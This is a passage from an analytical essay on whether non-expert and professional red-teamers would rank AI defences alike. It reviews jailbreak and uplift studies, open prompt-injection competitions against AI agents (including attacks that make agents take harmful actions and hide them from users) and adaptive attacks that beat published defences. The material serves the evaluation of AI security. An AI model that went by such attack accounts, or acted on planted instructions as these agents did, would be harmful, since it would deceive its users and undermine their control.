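The conditions favoured the students in several ways. They had 40 minutes for four bugs, while the professionals had 45 minutes for six and dealt with three interruptions imitating messages from a customer or manager. In absolute numbers the gap is therefore smaller, at about 2.2 bugs per student and 1.7 per professional. The students had also attended two training sessions, and this was their fifth experimental session but the professionals' first. Romano and colleagues doubt that practice made much difference, because the professionals already knew how to fix bugs, but they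 may not have been used to doing it in a timed test. The students also received bonus marks for taking part, while the professionals received nothing.

The result also varied by workplace. Students clearly outperformed the professionals at two offices but not at the third, where the staff averaged only two and a half years of experience and 45% had a master's degree in computing. Only 11 people took part there, so the comparison could have missed a real difference.

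Nobody in the experiment compared two methods, so it is not evidence about whether students would rank methods correctly. But it is a reason to interpret scores carefully. Professionals who attack an AI system for an hour in an unfamiliar format might do worse than students who have practised on it all term. A reader who took the professionals' scores as the most that skilled attackers could achieve would then underestimate the danger.

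### Storing passwords securely

*Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022) summarises studies that tested the same interventions on students, freelancers and developers employed by companies. Participants wrote the part of a website that registers new users and stores their passwords. The researchers told some of them to store the passwords securely and told others nothing about security. They also compared two programming frameworks. Spring has built-in functions for secure storage, while JSF leaves developers to arrange it themselves.

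The first study had 20 computer science students, and none of those without the instruction stored passwords securely. The researchers then added 20 more students. *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* reports that in the enlarged sample, only 2 of the 20 students without the instruction attempted a secure solution, compared with 14 of the 20 who had it.

For the next study, the researchers set up a front company and hired freelancers who believed they were doing an ordinary job. The freelancers behaved much like the students. According to a summary of the study by the security company Invicti, 18 of the 43 freelancers submitted code without secure storage, and 15 of those 18 had received no instruction about security. The researchers later repeated the study with freelancers who knew it was research, and found no significant effect of the deception.

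Company developers did better than either of the other groups, but the instruction improved their security too. Like the students, they generally made better choices with Spring than with JSF. *On Conducting Security Developer Studies with CS Students* (2020), which compared all three groups, found that the interventions had significant effects in every group. Naiakshina and colleagues therefore recommend using students in studies that measure security behaviour in relative terms.

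This is good evidence that the direction of an effect can carry over from students to professionals even when the level of performance doesn't. The students' results would have led to the same choice of framework as the company developers' results. However, the test was easy, because telling people to do something usually makes them more likely to do it, and there were only two frameworks to rank. The participants were also building a defence, and students who build defences the way professionals do might still attack them differently.

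### Attacking protected software

Experiments on obfuscation come closer to ranking defences. Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it still works but is harder for an attacker to understand, for example by replacing meaningful names with meaningless ones. Ceccato and colleagues had 74 students at three levels, from bachelor's to doctoral, work on obfuscated code. Feitelson reports in his review that the more advanced students did better but that obfuscation affected everyone in a similar way, a pattern in which rankings of defences carry over from one level to another.

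Elsewhere in the review, however, he writes that advanced students had no advantage over novices once the code was obfuscated. If so, obfuscation hindered the skilled students more, and the ranking of a defence that uses it could depend on who attacks. Soloway and Ehrlich offer a plausible explanation. They gave programming tasks to 145 students and found that the advanced ones did better mainly because they recognised common patterns and conventions. When a program broke those conventions, their performance fell almost to the novices' level. A defence that makes a system unfamiliar may therefore hinder experts more than beginners, at least until the experts learn the new patterns.

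Ceccato also studied professionals in *How professional hackers understand protected code while performing attack tasks*, which analyses reports from three penetration tests, or authorised attempts to break a company's software. Seven people made 459 annotations on the reports, which the researchers used to build a model of how the testers worked. The testers spent their time understanding the software, building attacks, choosing and customising tools, and defeating the protections or working around them. The analysis was qualitative and did not compare the testers with students, so it can't show whether the two groups would rank protections in the same order.

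Students and professionals might rank protections differently because they use tools differently. Feitelson notes that inexperienced participants in the student experiments worked out what the meaningless names stood for but didn't use their software's renaming function to restore meaningful ones, whereas the professionals adapted tools to the job. A protection that is tedious to undo by hand but quick to remove with a customised tool could therefore rank higher with students than with professionals, like the bakery's list of banned phrases.

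### Average performance and the best attacker

In most of these studies, students and professionals had different absolute scores, but large, simple effects often went in the same direction for both groups. There is much less evidence on whether the two groups rank several methods in the same order. Most experiments compared only two or three options, often with no clear difference between them. The known reversals involve techniques whose value depends on the user's skill, which may well be true of attacks and defences too.

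The comparison with software engineering fits people who judge AI systems better than people who attack them. A company that adopts a programming technique wants to know how it will affect typical staff, and a developer who hires people to label chatbot answers cares about their typical accuracy. Feitelson says that software researchers usually want to study normal practitioners, so rare people with exceptional ability are largely irrelevant to them. In security, whether a defence is any use may depend on those rare people. Even in ordinary programming, the gap between the best and worst performers can be very large, and in the 1968 debugging experiment it reached 28 to 1 on one measure.

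An average success rate can obscure the threat from a rare, highly skilled attacker. Suppose that one professional in a hundred can break defence A every time, while the rest break it in 10% of attempts, and that everyone breaks defence B in 20% of attempts. The average success rate against A is about 11%, so A looks stronger. A study with 18 professionals, the number in the experiment on requirements, would have only about a one in six chance of including someone who can always break A. Without such a person, the professionals would agree with the students that A is stronger. But if that rare attacker publishes the method, everyone else can use it, and A becomes the weaker defence.

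## What happened when experts and non-experts did the same AI safety or security task?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which students and professional red-teamers attack the same AI defences. In open competitions, people with very different levels of skill attack the same defences, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that most of the attacks may come from less experienced entrants, so an average over all entrants doesn't show how well experts do. A few studies have come closer by giving experts and non-experts the same or nearly the same task.

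### Testing four models for cultural bias

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence had two groups test the same four language models for cultural bias, such as stereotypes about women or people from rural areas. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) lists the first group as 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology, who came to Singapore from nine countries. The second group was 308 people from seven of those countries, who took part online over twelve days. An earlier announcement, IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, says the online group had to get the models to produce the same kinds of stereotypes.

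Participants flagged any answer they thought was biased, and trained annotators then accepted or rejected it. The annotators accepted 1,335 of the experts' 2,209 submissions (60.4%) and 1,887 of the online group's 3,104 (60.8%). Because participants submitted only answers they already believed were biased, these percentages measure how often the annotators agreed with the participants, not how often attacks succeeded. An attack success rate would also need to count the attempts that nobody flagged.

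The experts averaged about 25 accepted submissions each if all 54 took part (IMDA puts the figure at about 30), compared with about six each for online participants. But the experts were at an organised event with time set aside for the task, while online participants could log in for as long as they liked, so the difference could be due to effort as much as knowledge.

These totals combine all four models, so they can't show whether the two groups would rank the models alike. Counting accepted submissions for each model wouldn't be enough to show this either. IMDA assigned each country three of the four models, partly based on which languages the models supported, and participants chose which of the three to question. A model could have more accepted submissions just because more people chose it.

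A fairer analysis would rank each country's three models by the share of conversations that led to an accepted submission, once for the experts and once for the online group, and compare the two rankings. That would give seven comparisons, one for each country in both events. If the rankings were unrelated, about one of the seven pairs would match by chance.

Even a close match between the experts and the online group would be little evidence about professional red-teamers, because the experts knew about culture and language and few were experts in AI. The task also required little skill in attacking. The organisers told participants to write as ordinary users would and to avoid hacking techniques, and 86% of the experts' accepted submissions took a single prompt, although the scoring rewarded short attempts. The experts had also helped choose which biases to test for, so the online group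 had expert guidance.

### Jailbreaks by novices and experienced users

*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) compares attackers more directly, though with only one target. The researchers asked 92 people to get GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to write a believable fake news story, as detailed as possible. Participants first rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The 46 who chose 5 or below counted as novices, and the other 46 counted as experts. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts. All participants could try as many times as they liked and stop whenever they wanted.

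The researchers scored the responses by hand and recorded each person's best score and total score. Experts more often had a best score of 2 or 3, while some novices never scored above 0. Experts also tended to have higher totals, though a total depends partly on how long someone keeps trying.

The paper reports no significance test for the difference between novices and experts. Its only test of success compared people who had ChatGPT's help with people who didn't, and found no significant difference (p = 0.1159). The design could have shown whether ChatGPT helped novices and experts to different degrees, but the paper doesn't report this.

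Participants rated their own expertise, and relatively few gave themselves 8 or more, so "expert" is too strong a word here. The study compares beginners with people who felt they knew something about jailbreaking. Professionals might have done much better than either group.

The two groups also worked differently. Of the 46 novices, 39 started by sending the request unchanged, compared with 11 of the 46 experts. This approach failed every time. Most experts then borrowed from existing jailbreaks. Novices who used their own ideas produced a wider variety of prompts, perhaps because they had seen fewer examples.

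This difference could affect a ranking of defences. The professionals got round the bakery's list of banned phrases, but people who know only the well-known jailbreaks might do worse than beginners against a defence trained to recognise those jailbreaks, because the beginners' prompts would be less like the ones it was trained on. The experiment couldn't test this because everyone attacked the same model with the same protections.

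GPT-3.5 was also easy to attack. When the researchers had an automated system rework 766 of the participants' failed prompts, 729 of the reworked versions succeeded. A gap between novices and experts on GPT-3.5 may be a poor predictor of how they would compare on a model that resists most attacks.

### Hacking with an AI assistant

Two other experiments were uplift studies, which measured how much access to an AI model improved experts' and non-experts' performance on a task. They can show whether an estimate of the model's effect carries over from one group to another, but not whether a ranking of defences does, because nobody attacks the AI.

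Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, tested whether Meta's Llama 3 405B model made people better at hacking. They recruited 62 volunteers from Meta's staff. Half were experts in offensive security (breaking into systems), and the other half had technical backgrounds but not that expertise. Everyone spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine but no language model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Llama's help. The researchers mainly measured how many phases of the attack each person completed, such as finding a vulnerability or exploiting it.

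Novices completed 22% more phases with the model and took about nine minutes less per phase. Experts completed 6% fewer phases with it, though they were nearly two minutes faster per phase. Neither change in the number of phases was statistically significant, and Wan and colleagues give no confidence intervals for them. They note that results varied so much from person to person that the experiment could detect only large effects. The opposite changes are therefore too weak to count as evidence of a reversal.

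Everyone used the model in the second stage, so its effect is hard to separate from anything else that differed between the first hour and the second. Participants may have reused what they had just learned, and some may have been short of time because the second stage ran into their meetings. One challenge may also have been a little harder than the other.

If practice alone had raised the novices' results by 15% and left the experts' unchanged, the model's own effect would be a gain of about 6% for novices and a loss of 6% for experts. If tiredness and time pressure had instead cut both groups' results by 10%, the model would have raised novices' results by about 36% and experts' by about 4%. The apparent difference in direction between the groups would then have come from the order of the stages.

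The comparison may exaggerate how much more the model helped novices, because they probably had more to learn from the first hour. If the order had affected both groups equally, its effect would cancel out, and the comparison would still support the conclusion that novices benefited more. Wan and colleagues could have avoided much of this problem by randomising the order of the stages and of the challenges.

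### Biology research with GPT-4

For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 and internet access, and the other half internet access only. Participants had up to five hours to answer five research questions, in random order, about the stages of creating a biological threat. Specialists scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4.

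Both groups did better on average with GPT-4, and the experts gained more:

| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in accuracy (out of 10) | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Average gain in completeness (out of 10) | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Version of GPT-4 | Research version that didn't refuse | Standard version |
| Conversations with a refusal or technical error | About 1% | About 10% |
| Daily use of language models before the study | Very few | About half |

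None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for testing several outcomes. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that outcome, but doesn't say which group this applies to.

Each arm had only 25 people, so the estimates are imprecise. If people's average accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 2 points (an assumption, for illustration), the 95% confidence interval would be about −0.2 to 2.0 for the experts' gain and −0.9 to 1.4 for the students'. The interval for the experts' gain minus the students' would be about −0.9 to 2.2, so the results would be consistent with students gaining more than experts.

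The two groups also used different versions of GPT-4. OpenAI gave its vetted experts a version that answered dangerous questions directly, partly because the experts were less used to language models. Students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. The experts' larger gain might come from their knowledge of biology, from the model's more direct answers, or from both. Statistical adjustment cannot separate these explanations, because the two groups had no version in common.

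OpenAI also did not draw strong conclusions from comparing the groups, but for a different reason. The students, whose median age was 25, were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended, so the gap between them and the experts may have been unusually small.

In Meta's experiment, novices seemed to benefit more from the model, while in OpenAI's, experts did. The experiments used different tasks, models and designs, and neither pattern is statistically reliable, so the results don't contradict each other. But they don't support a general rule that AI helps one group more than the other. A developer who measured a model's effect on students wouldn't know whether to adjust the estimate up or down for experts.

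### Newer experiments without a full comparison

The models in those experiments are now several generations old. More recent uplift studies have used better models, but they have mostly recruited novices.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes one novice, a member of the research team, who solved four of the five hacking competition challenges she attempted with the help of an AI hacking system. The paper compares her results with those of competitors on the same challenges, grouped by self-rated skill. Very few competitors reported their results, and four of the challenges had reports from only one to three self-described experts each. These experts solved every challenge they reported on, so their results can't rank the challenges by difficulty. On the first challenge, two of the four beginners succeeded, as did everyone who rated themselves above beginner.

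Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave computer-based biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Some could use several language models, while others had only the internet. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the percentages is closer to 3.5.

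Zhang and colleagues also had scores from experts on four of the eight sets of problems. The experts had used the internet but no language models. Novices with language models beat them on three of the four. Three of the tests had the same format, in which people had to pick out all the correct statements from a list:

| Test | Novices with language models | Experts with internet only |
|---|---|---|
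| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.310 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.277 | 0.222 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.325 |

Scores can rank tests by difficulty, just as attackers' results can rank defences, and the two groups' rankings differed. Experts scored highest on the molecular biology test, while novices with language models scored lowest on it. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is −0.33, but with only three tests and some small gaps between scores, this could easily be chance. The groups also had different tools, and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

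No experts used the language models, so the experiment can't show how much the models would have helped them. On the molecular biology test, language models working alone scored 0.492, nearly twice the score of novices who used them. Novices evidently failed to elicit the models' best answers or rejected some good ones. Experts might make fewer of these mistakes, in which case the models could widen the gap between experts and novices. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that even people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and assess the answers.

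"Novice" here meant a novice in biology, and some participants were expert red-teamers or had experience prompting or evaluating language models. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with access to the models showed no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. That might not hold for people who are new to both biology and language models.

### What a study of novices can't show

Laboratory work is a harder test of whether AI can replace expertise, because people need practical skills as well as information. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot study in which people with no laboratory experience had either the internet alone or the internet and ChatGPT o1. The study was too small to produce statistically significant results.

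Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much larger trial that randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to work with or without language models. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on laboratory tasks like those involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed the main series of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the models might have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely. In a later analysis that combined results from all the tasks, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.42 times as likely with the models (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

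Even a precise result for novices wouldn't show how much the models would help experts. Suppose a model raises novices' success rate from 7% to 10%, and experts succeed 60% of the time without it. If the model shifted everyone's results equally on the logit scale, the experts' rate would rise to about 69%. If it only gave advice that experts already knew, their rate would stay at 60%. If experts could use advice that novices couldn't follow, their rate might rise to 80%.

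Among novices, Hong and colleagues found no significant evidence that experience in biology changed the models' effect on one task, growing cells (P = 0.27). But they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of practical experience in the main laboratory techniques, and 84% of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point measure of biology experience. Participants' experience varied too little for the trial to detect an effect that appears only after years of training. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may gain more because they can spot wrong answers and ask better follow-up questions.

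Expert predictions may not be a reliable substitute for results from a missing group, although they are cheaper to collect. In a survey related to the trial, subject specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of people would complete the main tasks without language models and 27% would complete them with the models. They overestimated both success rates, and the large benefit they expected from the models didn't appear. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that either experts or novices can reliably predict how the other group would rank a set of defences.

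## What can open red-teaming competitions tell us about expert rankings?

Anyone can sign up for an open red-teaming competition and attack a set of AI models for prize money. The organisers count the successful attacks and publish a ranking of the models. The data could show whether professionals' attacks produce the same ranking as beginners' attacks, but the published rankings combine everyone's attempts.

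### How a competition ranks models

The AI security company Gray Swan has held two large competitions of this kind. Both targeted AI agents, models that can take actions such as sending an email or buying something. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the Agent Red Teaming challenge of March and April 2025, in which entrants could attack an agent by chatting with it or by planting instructions in material it would read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which allowed only planted instructions. In most of the Arena's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from its user.

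| | Agent Red Teaming challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About a month | Three weeks |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| ASR, lowest to highest model | 1.47% to 6.49% | 0.5% to 8.5% |

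Gray Swan (2025) hid the models' names during the first competition, so entrants couldn't pick a target by its reputation. In the Arena, each participant saw a different set of made-up model names in alphabetical order, with the first selected by default, so the starting model was random. Entrants could then switch to any model and scenario. The 2025 challenge awarded prizes for the total number of successful attacks, for speed, and for being the first to break a model.

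Software did most of the judging. In the Arena, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply against criteria such as concealment. In the 2025 challenge, automated judges made the first decision, and entrants could appeal to human experts from government AI institutes. Entrants have a reason to appeal a rejected attack but not a wrongly accepted one, so appeals probably correct more wrongful rejections than wrongful acceptances. If a judge wrongly accepts attacks more often for one model than for another, appeals won't correct the ranking.

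A model's ASR in these competitions pools everyone's attempts on it, and it depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Arena entrants could see how an agent responded before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, and they submitted about a quarter of their attempts. Across all models, 12.8% of submissions succeeded, but only 3.2% of attempts did. The published ranking uses attempts, so someone who makes 1,000 of them affects it 1,000 times as much as someone who makes one.

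### A few entrants make most of the attempts

In an appendix to the Arena paper, Dziemian and colleagues report that the top 50 of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of attempts, and about the same share of submissions and of successful attacks.

A small group can therefore decide the ranking even if most entrants' results would reverse it. Suppose the top 50 break model X in 2% of their attempts and model Y in 3%, while everyone else breaks X in 9% and Y in 3%. If the top 50 make 88% of the attempts on each model, the pooled rates are 2.8% for X and 3.0% for Y. The competition would rank X as more secure, although the other entrants, nearly nine in ten of the total, broke X three times as often as Y.

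The 50 may stand out more for their persistence than for the quality of a typical attempt. If the same people led on both attempts and successes, they made about 88% of each, so their success rate per attempt was close to everyone else's. But the 50 people with the most attempts may not be the 50 with the most successes, and persistent people may take on harder targets, which would lower their success rate.

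There is better evidence that a few people found the most reusable attacks. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios, and describe the top five. Four different people wrote the first four groups, one person per group. The largest group worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models, so its author could succeed many times by making small changes to one idea.

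Some leading entrants are professionals. Gray Swan profiles a competitor who tied for first place in the 2025 challenge with 924 successful attacks. He worked in application security at the games company Blizzard and is also a red-team engineer at Gray Swan. One caption in the 2025 paper calls the participants "expert red-teamers", but entry was open to the public, and the Arena paper describes entrants with varying levels of experience. Even if a competition's ranking matched a professional team's, it would be weak evidence that students or ordinary users can predict expert rankings, because professionals might have had a large influence on both.

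### What can change the order

Letting entrants choose their targets creates another problem, because models may face different mixes of easy and hard tasks. In the 2025 challenge, planted instructions succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, and direct chat attacks 5.7%. Suppose two equally secure agents both have these rates. If entrants use planted instructions in 10% of their attempts on the first agent and 30% on the second, the pooled rates would be 7.8% and 12.1%, so the second would look weaker only because entrants attacked it differently.

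Differences in which scenarios the models faced may also have affected the bottom of the Arena ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest ASR, at 8.5%. Its rate was 16.2% in scenarios where the agent operated a computer through screenshots, and 8.9% in those where it called tools through text. Three of the other models couldn't process images, so they never faced the computer scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues say that Gemini would still have come last without those scenarios, but by a much smaller margin.

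Models that join late may face better-prepared attackers. Suppose entrants succeed in 1% of attempts during the first half of a competition and 3% during the second, because they have learned what works. If attempts are spread evenly, a model that takes part throughout would have an attack success rate of 2%, while an equally secure model that joins halfway would have a rate of 3%. According to the 2025 paper, this may have raised the rate for OpenAI's o3, which the organisers added late. GPT-5.1 joined the Arena only for the second main wave, which also had different scenarios, so it would be fairer to compare it only with other models' results from that wave.

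The Arena data suggest that learning didn't greatly change the overall results. For each model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, and the models' ranking stayed largely stable. Attack success rates for several models did rise more steeply between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because entrants had found an effective attack and were reusing it.

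Dziemian and colleagues also argue that uneven attention doesn't explain the ranking, since between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models and the number of attackers had no clear relationship with ASR. This only partly supports their argument, because when 50 people do most of the work, two models can each have 150 attackers but get very different amounts of attention from the best attackers. Each model also faced only about a third of the entrants, so the competition wasn't a crossed experiment.

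A later test removed some of this unevenness. Dziemian and colleagues chose 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine from each combination of model and scenario, and ran them against every model that could process them. Claude Opus 4.5 was again the most secure, with an ASR of 2.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer last, with a rate of 45%, compared with 51% for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and 53% for Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B. These attacks had all succeeded at least once, so the rates are much higher than in the competition and only the order is comparable.

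Claude Opus 4.5 led on other measures too. Entrants broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini in all 37. Gemini's 8.5% is 17 times Opus's 0.5%, so the biases described here would have to be very large to reverse their order. The order of models with similar scores is much less certain. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 1.3%, a gap that a few persistent entrants could have produced.

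### Attacks that work on several models

The same test showed how often attacks that beat one model also work on others. Of the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% succeeded against each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Similarly, in the 2025 challenge, attacks that beat secure models tended to beat weaker ones. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about that competition, Zou says that 15% to 50% of attacks also work on other models.

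This is transfer of attacks between models, which is different from transfer of rankings between groups of evaluators. A single attack might work on every model and so give no information about how they rank.

But one pattern of attack transfer would guarantee ranking transfer. Suppose every attack that beats a secure model also beats a weaker one. Whatever mixture of attacks a group uses,

P(attack beats the secure model) ≤ P(attack beats the weaker model)

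because the attacks counted on the left are all counted on the right as well. If students and experts each used the same mixture of attacks on both models, neither group could find the secure model weaker, however much their skills differed.

For Opus and the weakest models, the Arena results are at least compatible with this pattern. Depending on the other model, 19% to 56% of the attacks that beat Opus failed against it, which seems to conflict with the pattern, but some of these failures may be due to chance. Attacks often fail when someone runs them again on the same model. On the Claude and GPT models, attacks that had already worked on a model succeeded on it again in at least half of cases.

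The evidence covers only attacks that Arena entrants happened to find, and experts might find one that exploits a peculiarity of Opus and works on no other model. The argument also assumes that people use the same attacks on both models, but a skilled attacker adapts to the target. The pattern would not hold for the bakery's two defences. A reworded request may get past only the list of banned phrases, while a familiar one may get past only the other check. Neither set of successful attacks contains the other, so the ranking depends on which attacks people try.

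In the 2025 challenge, models from the same developer also tended to have similar weaknesses. An expert who specialises in one developer's models could therefore rank all of them lower than other experts do.

### Manual and automated attacks on Crucible

Crucible, a platform run by the security company Dreadnode, offers challenges in which people try to get around a language model's protections, for example to extract a secret. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of these challenges over 400 days. They compared people who typed their own requests with people who used programs to send them.

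Participation was again very unequal. The median user made 18 attempts, while the most active made 37,698, or nearly 18% of the total. About 41% of users never solved a challenge.

Users who automated at least some of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. These figures measure whether each user eventually solved each challenge, so they aren't comparable with the Arena's rates per attempt. Only 1.97% of individual attempts on Crucible succeeded.

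The difference of about 22 percentage points doesn't show that automation caused the extra success, because users chose whether to automate. Those who wrote attack programs may have known more about security or been more determined. Automated sessions also averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual sessions. If each attempt had an independent 1.97% chance of success, eight attempts would solve a challenge about 15% of the time, and 472 almost always would.

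The classification method adds to the problem. Mulla and colleagues had no direct record of who used a program, so they inferred it from the requests using rules, a statistical classifier and language models. Their initial rules labelled sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated. Someone who gave up after three requests therefore counted as a manual attacker, which lowers the manual success rate.

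Mulla and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to automate when a challenge is hard, which could also bias the comparison. This doesn't seem to explain the overall gap. Based on the rounded figures in their table, manual users would have succeeded about 48% of the time if they had chosen challenges in the same proportions as automated users, which is almost exactly their actual rate. The gap could still come from the users' skill and persistence, a real advantage from automation, or both.

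The table also allows a rough test of ranking transfer, with challenges in place of defences. Ten challenges each had about 15 or more users who automated. Ranking these challenges by manual success and by automated success gives a Kendall's tau of 0.67, if ties count as neither agreement nor disagreement. Both groups found the same challenges easy, and most of the disagreement was about the hard ones. Among manual users, none solved "deeptweak" and 33% solved "extractor". Among automated users, 56% solved deeptweak and 27% solved extractor, but these two rates come from only about 15 people each, so the reversal could be due to chance.

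### Comparisons with professional teams

Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat the Arena every quarter with new scenarios and models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, followed by a three-week public contest with larger prizes. These rounds could show how reliable the rankings are if the organisers kept some models and scenarios the same throughout. Otherwise, new tasks or model updates might explain a change in the rankings.

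No developer or organiser seems to have published a comparison between a competition's ranking and a professional team's ranking of the same models. Reflection AI's report shows why developers' own documents rarely provide one. The company paid for 1,500 hours of outside red-teaming and made more than 2,000 attack attempts internally. This work tested versions of its own model, Beam, and helped improve it because some of the failures went into training, but it couldn't rank Beam against other developers' models.

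Reflection AI also commissioned tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Shade learned partly from attacks people used in Gray Swan's competitions, so its results aren't an independent check on the competition results. The tests with planted instructions used a version of Shade that Gray Swan had trained against Claude models, and Reflection AI advises caution in using that version to compare models.

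The nearest thing to a professional ranking comes from researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four models by how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak them into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The researchers found no jailbreak costing less than an estimated $14,000 that worked across such requests on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to jailbreak, and costs across the four models differed by a factor of more than 100.

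In the Arena, attacks also succeeded less often against older Claude and GPT models than against Grok and Gemini models. Both exercises therefore put the same two of these four developers ahead, which is encouraging but would happen by chance one time in six. The exercises also tested different versions of the models and used different kinds of attack. FAR.AI tested the safeguards around the models, whereas the Arena's organisers asked vendors to switch off any extra filters.

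Models from the same developer can also differ a lot, so predicting a ranking from the developer's name is risky. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results for three versions of GPT-5.6 on a prompt-injection benchmark. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna.

### A reanalysis that existing data would allow

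The competitions have already collected much of the data needed for a better test. The organisers could rank the models once using the top entrants' attempts and again using everyone else's, then compare the two rankings. Gray Swan holds the Arena data and has shared the full set with the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI, the AI centre at NIST, so three organisations could do this without recruiting new participants.

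The analysts would first need a fair way to identify the top entrants. Choosing the people with the most successes and then ranking models by those same successes would mix skill with luck. It would be better to choose the entrants using the first main wave and rank the models using the second. Entrants can also collect more successes by making more attempts, so the analysts could repeat the test with a measure of skill that adjusts for the number of attempts and the difficulty of the targets.

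The analysts would next make the models' scores comparable. For each group, they could calculate each model's success rate in every scenario, then average across the scenarios that all the models faced, giving each scenario equal weight. Capping the number of attempts per person would stop one or two enthusiasts from deciding the result. The analysts could also compare pairs of models using only people who had attacked both, which would remove some of the effects of letting people choose which models to attack.

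The analysts could then calculate Kendall's tau between the two rankings and compare it with the tau between rankings from two random halves of the top entrants. To estimate uncertainty, they should resample people rather than individual attempts.

The Arena may be too small to compare models with similar scores. The 414 less active people made roughly 33,000 attempts, or about 2,500 per model. If their success rates matched the published ones, they would have broken Claude Opus 4.5 about 13 times, Sonnet 25 times and Haiku 33 times. Those counts are enough to distinguish Opus from Gemini, which they would have broken more than 200 times, but not Sonnet from Haiku. Using only the second wave would leave even less data. The 2025 challenge had over six times as many attempts, so it would be better to analyze first.

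Even a clear result would only compare the most successful entrants with the rest, and some of the most successful may be talented amateurs. The analysts would need to know entrants' occupations to compare professionals with everyone else. Organisers of future rounds could add a question about experience to the registration form.

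## Does a defence that ranks well against weak attackers rank well against strong ones?

Researchers have tested many defences against both weak and strong attackers, but the attackers were mostly programs and language models. These tests can substitute for the missing comparison of students and experts only if strong attackers differ from weak ones roughly as experts differ from students.

Automated attackers resemble human ones only in part. Like a good professional, a strong automated attacker makes many attempts, learns from each one and may know how the defence works. But the weakest attacker in these tests is often a static attack, a fixed text written before anyone saw the defence. The bakery's staff would be making a static attack if they copied a list of tricks that had worked on other shops' chatbots and never changed a word. Even a beginner usually rewords a request after a refusal,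 so most students are probably stronger than this. The comparison also treats strength as one quantity, like the skill s in the logit model, but experts may succeed with methods that a weaker attacker would never try, however long it had.

### Twelve defences that looked strong

In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to how the defence behaves. For *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, usually against static attacks or automated ones not tailored to the defence. The adaptive attacks succeeded on more than 90% of test cases for most of the 12.

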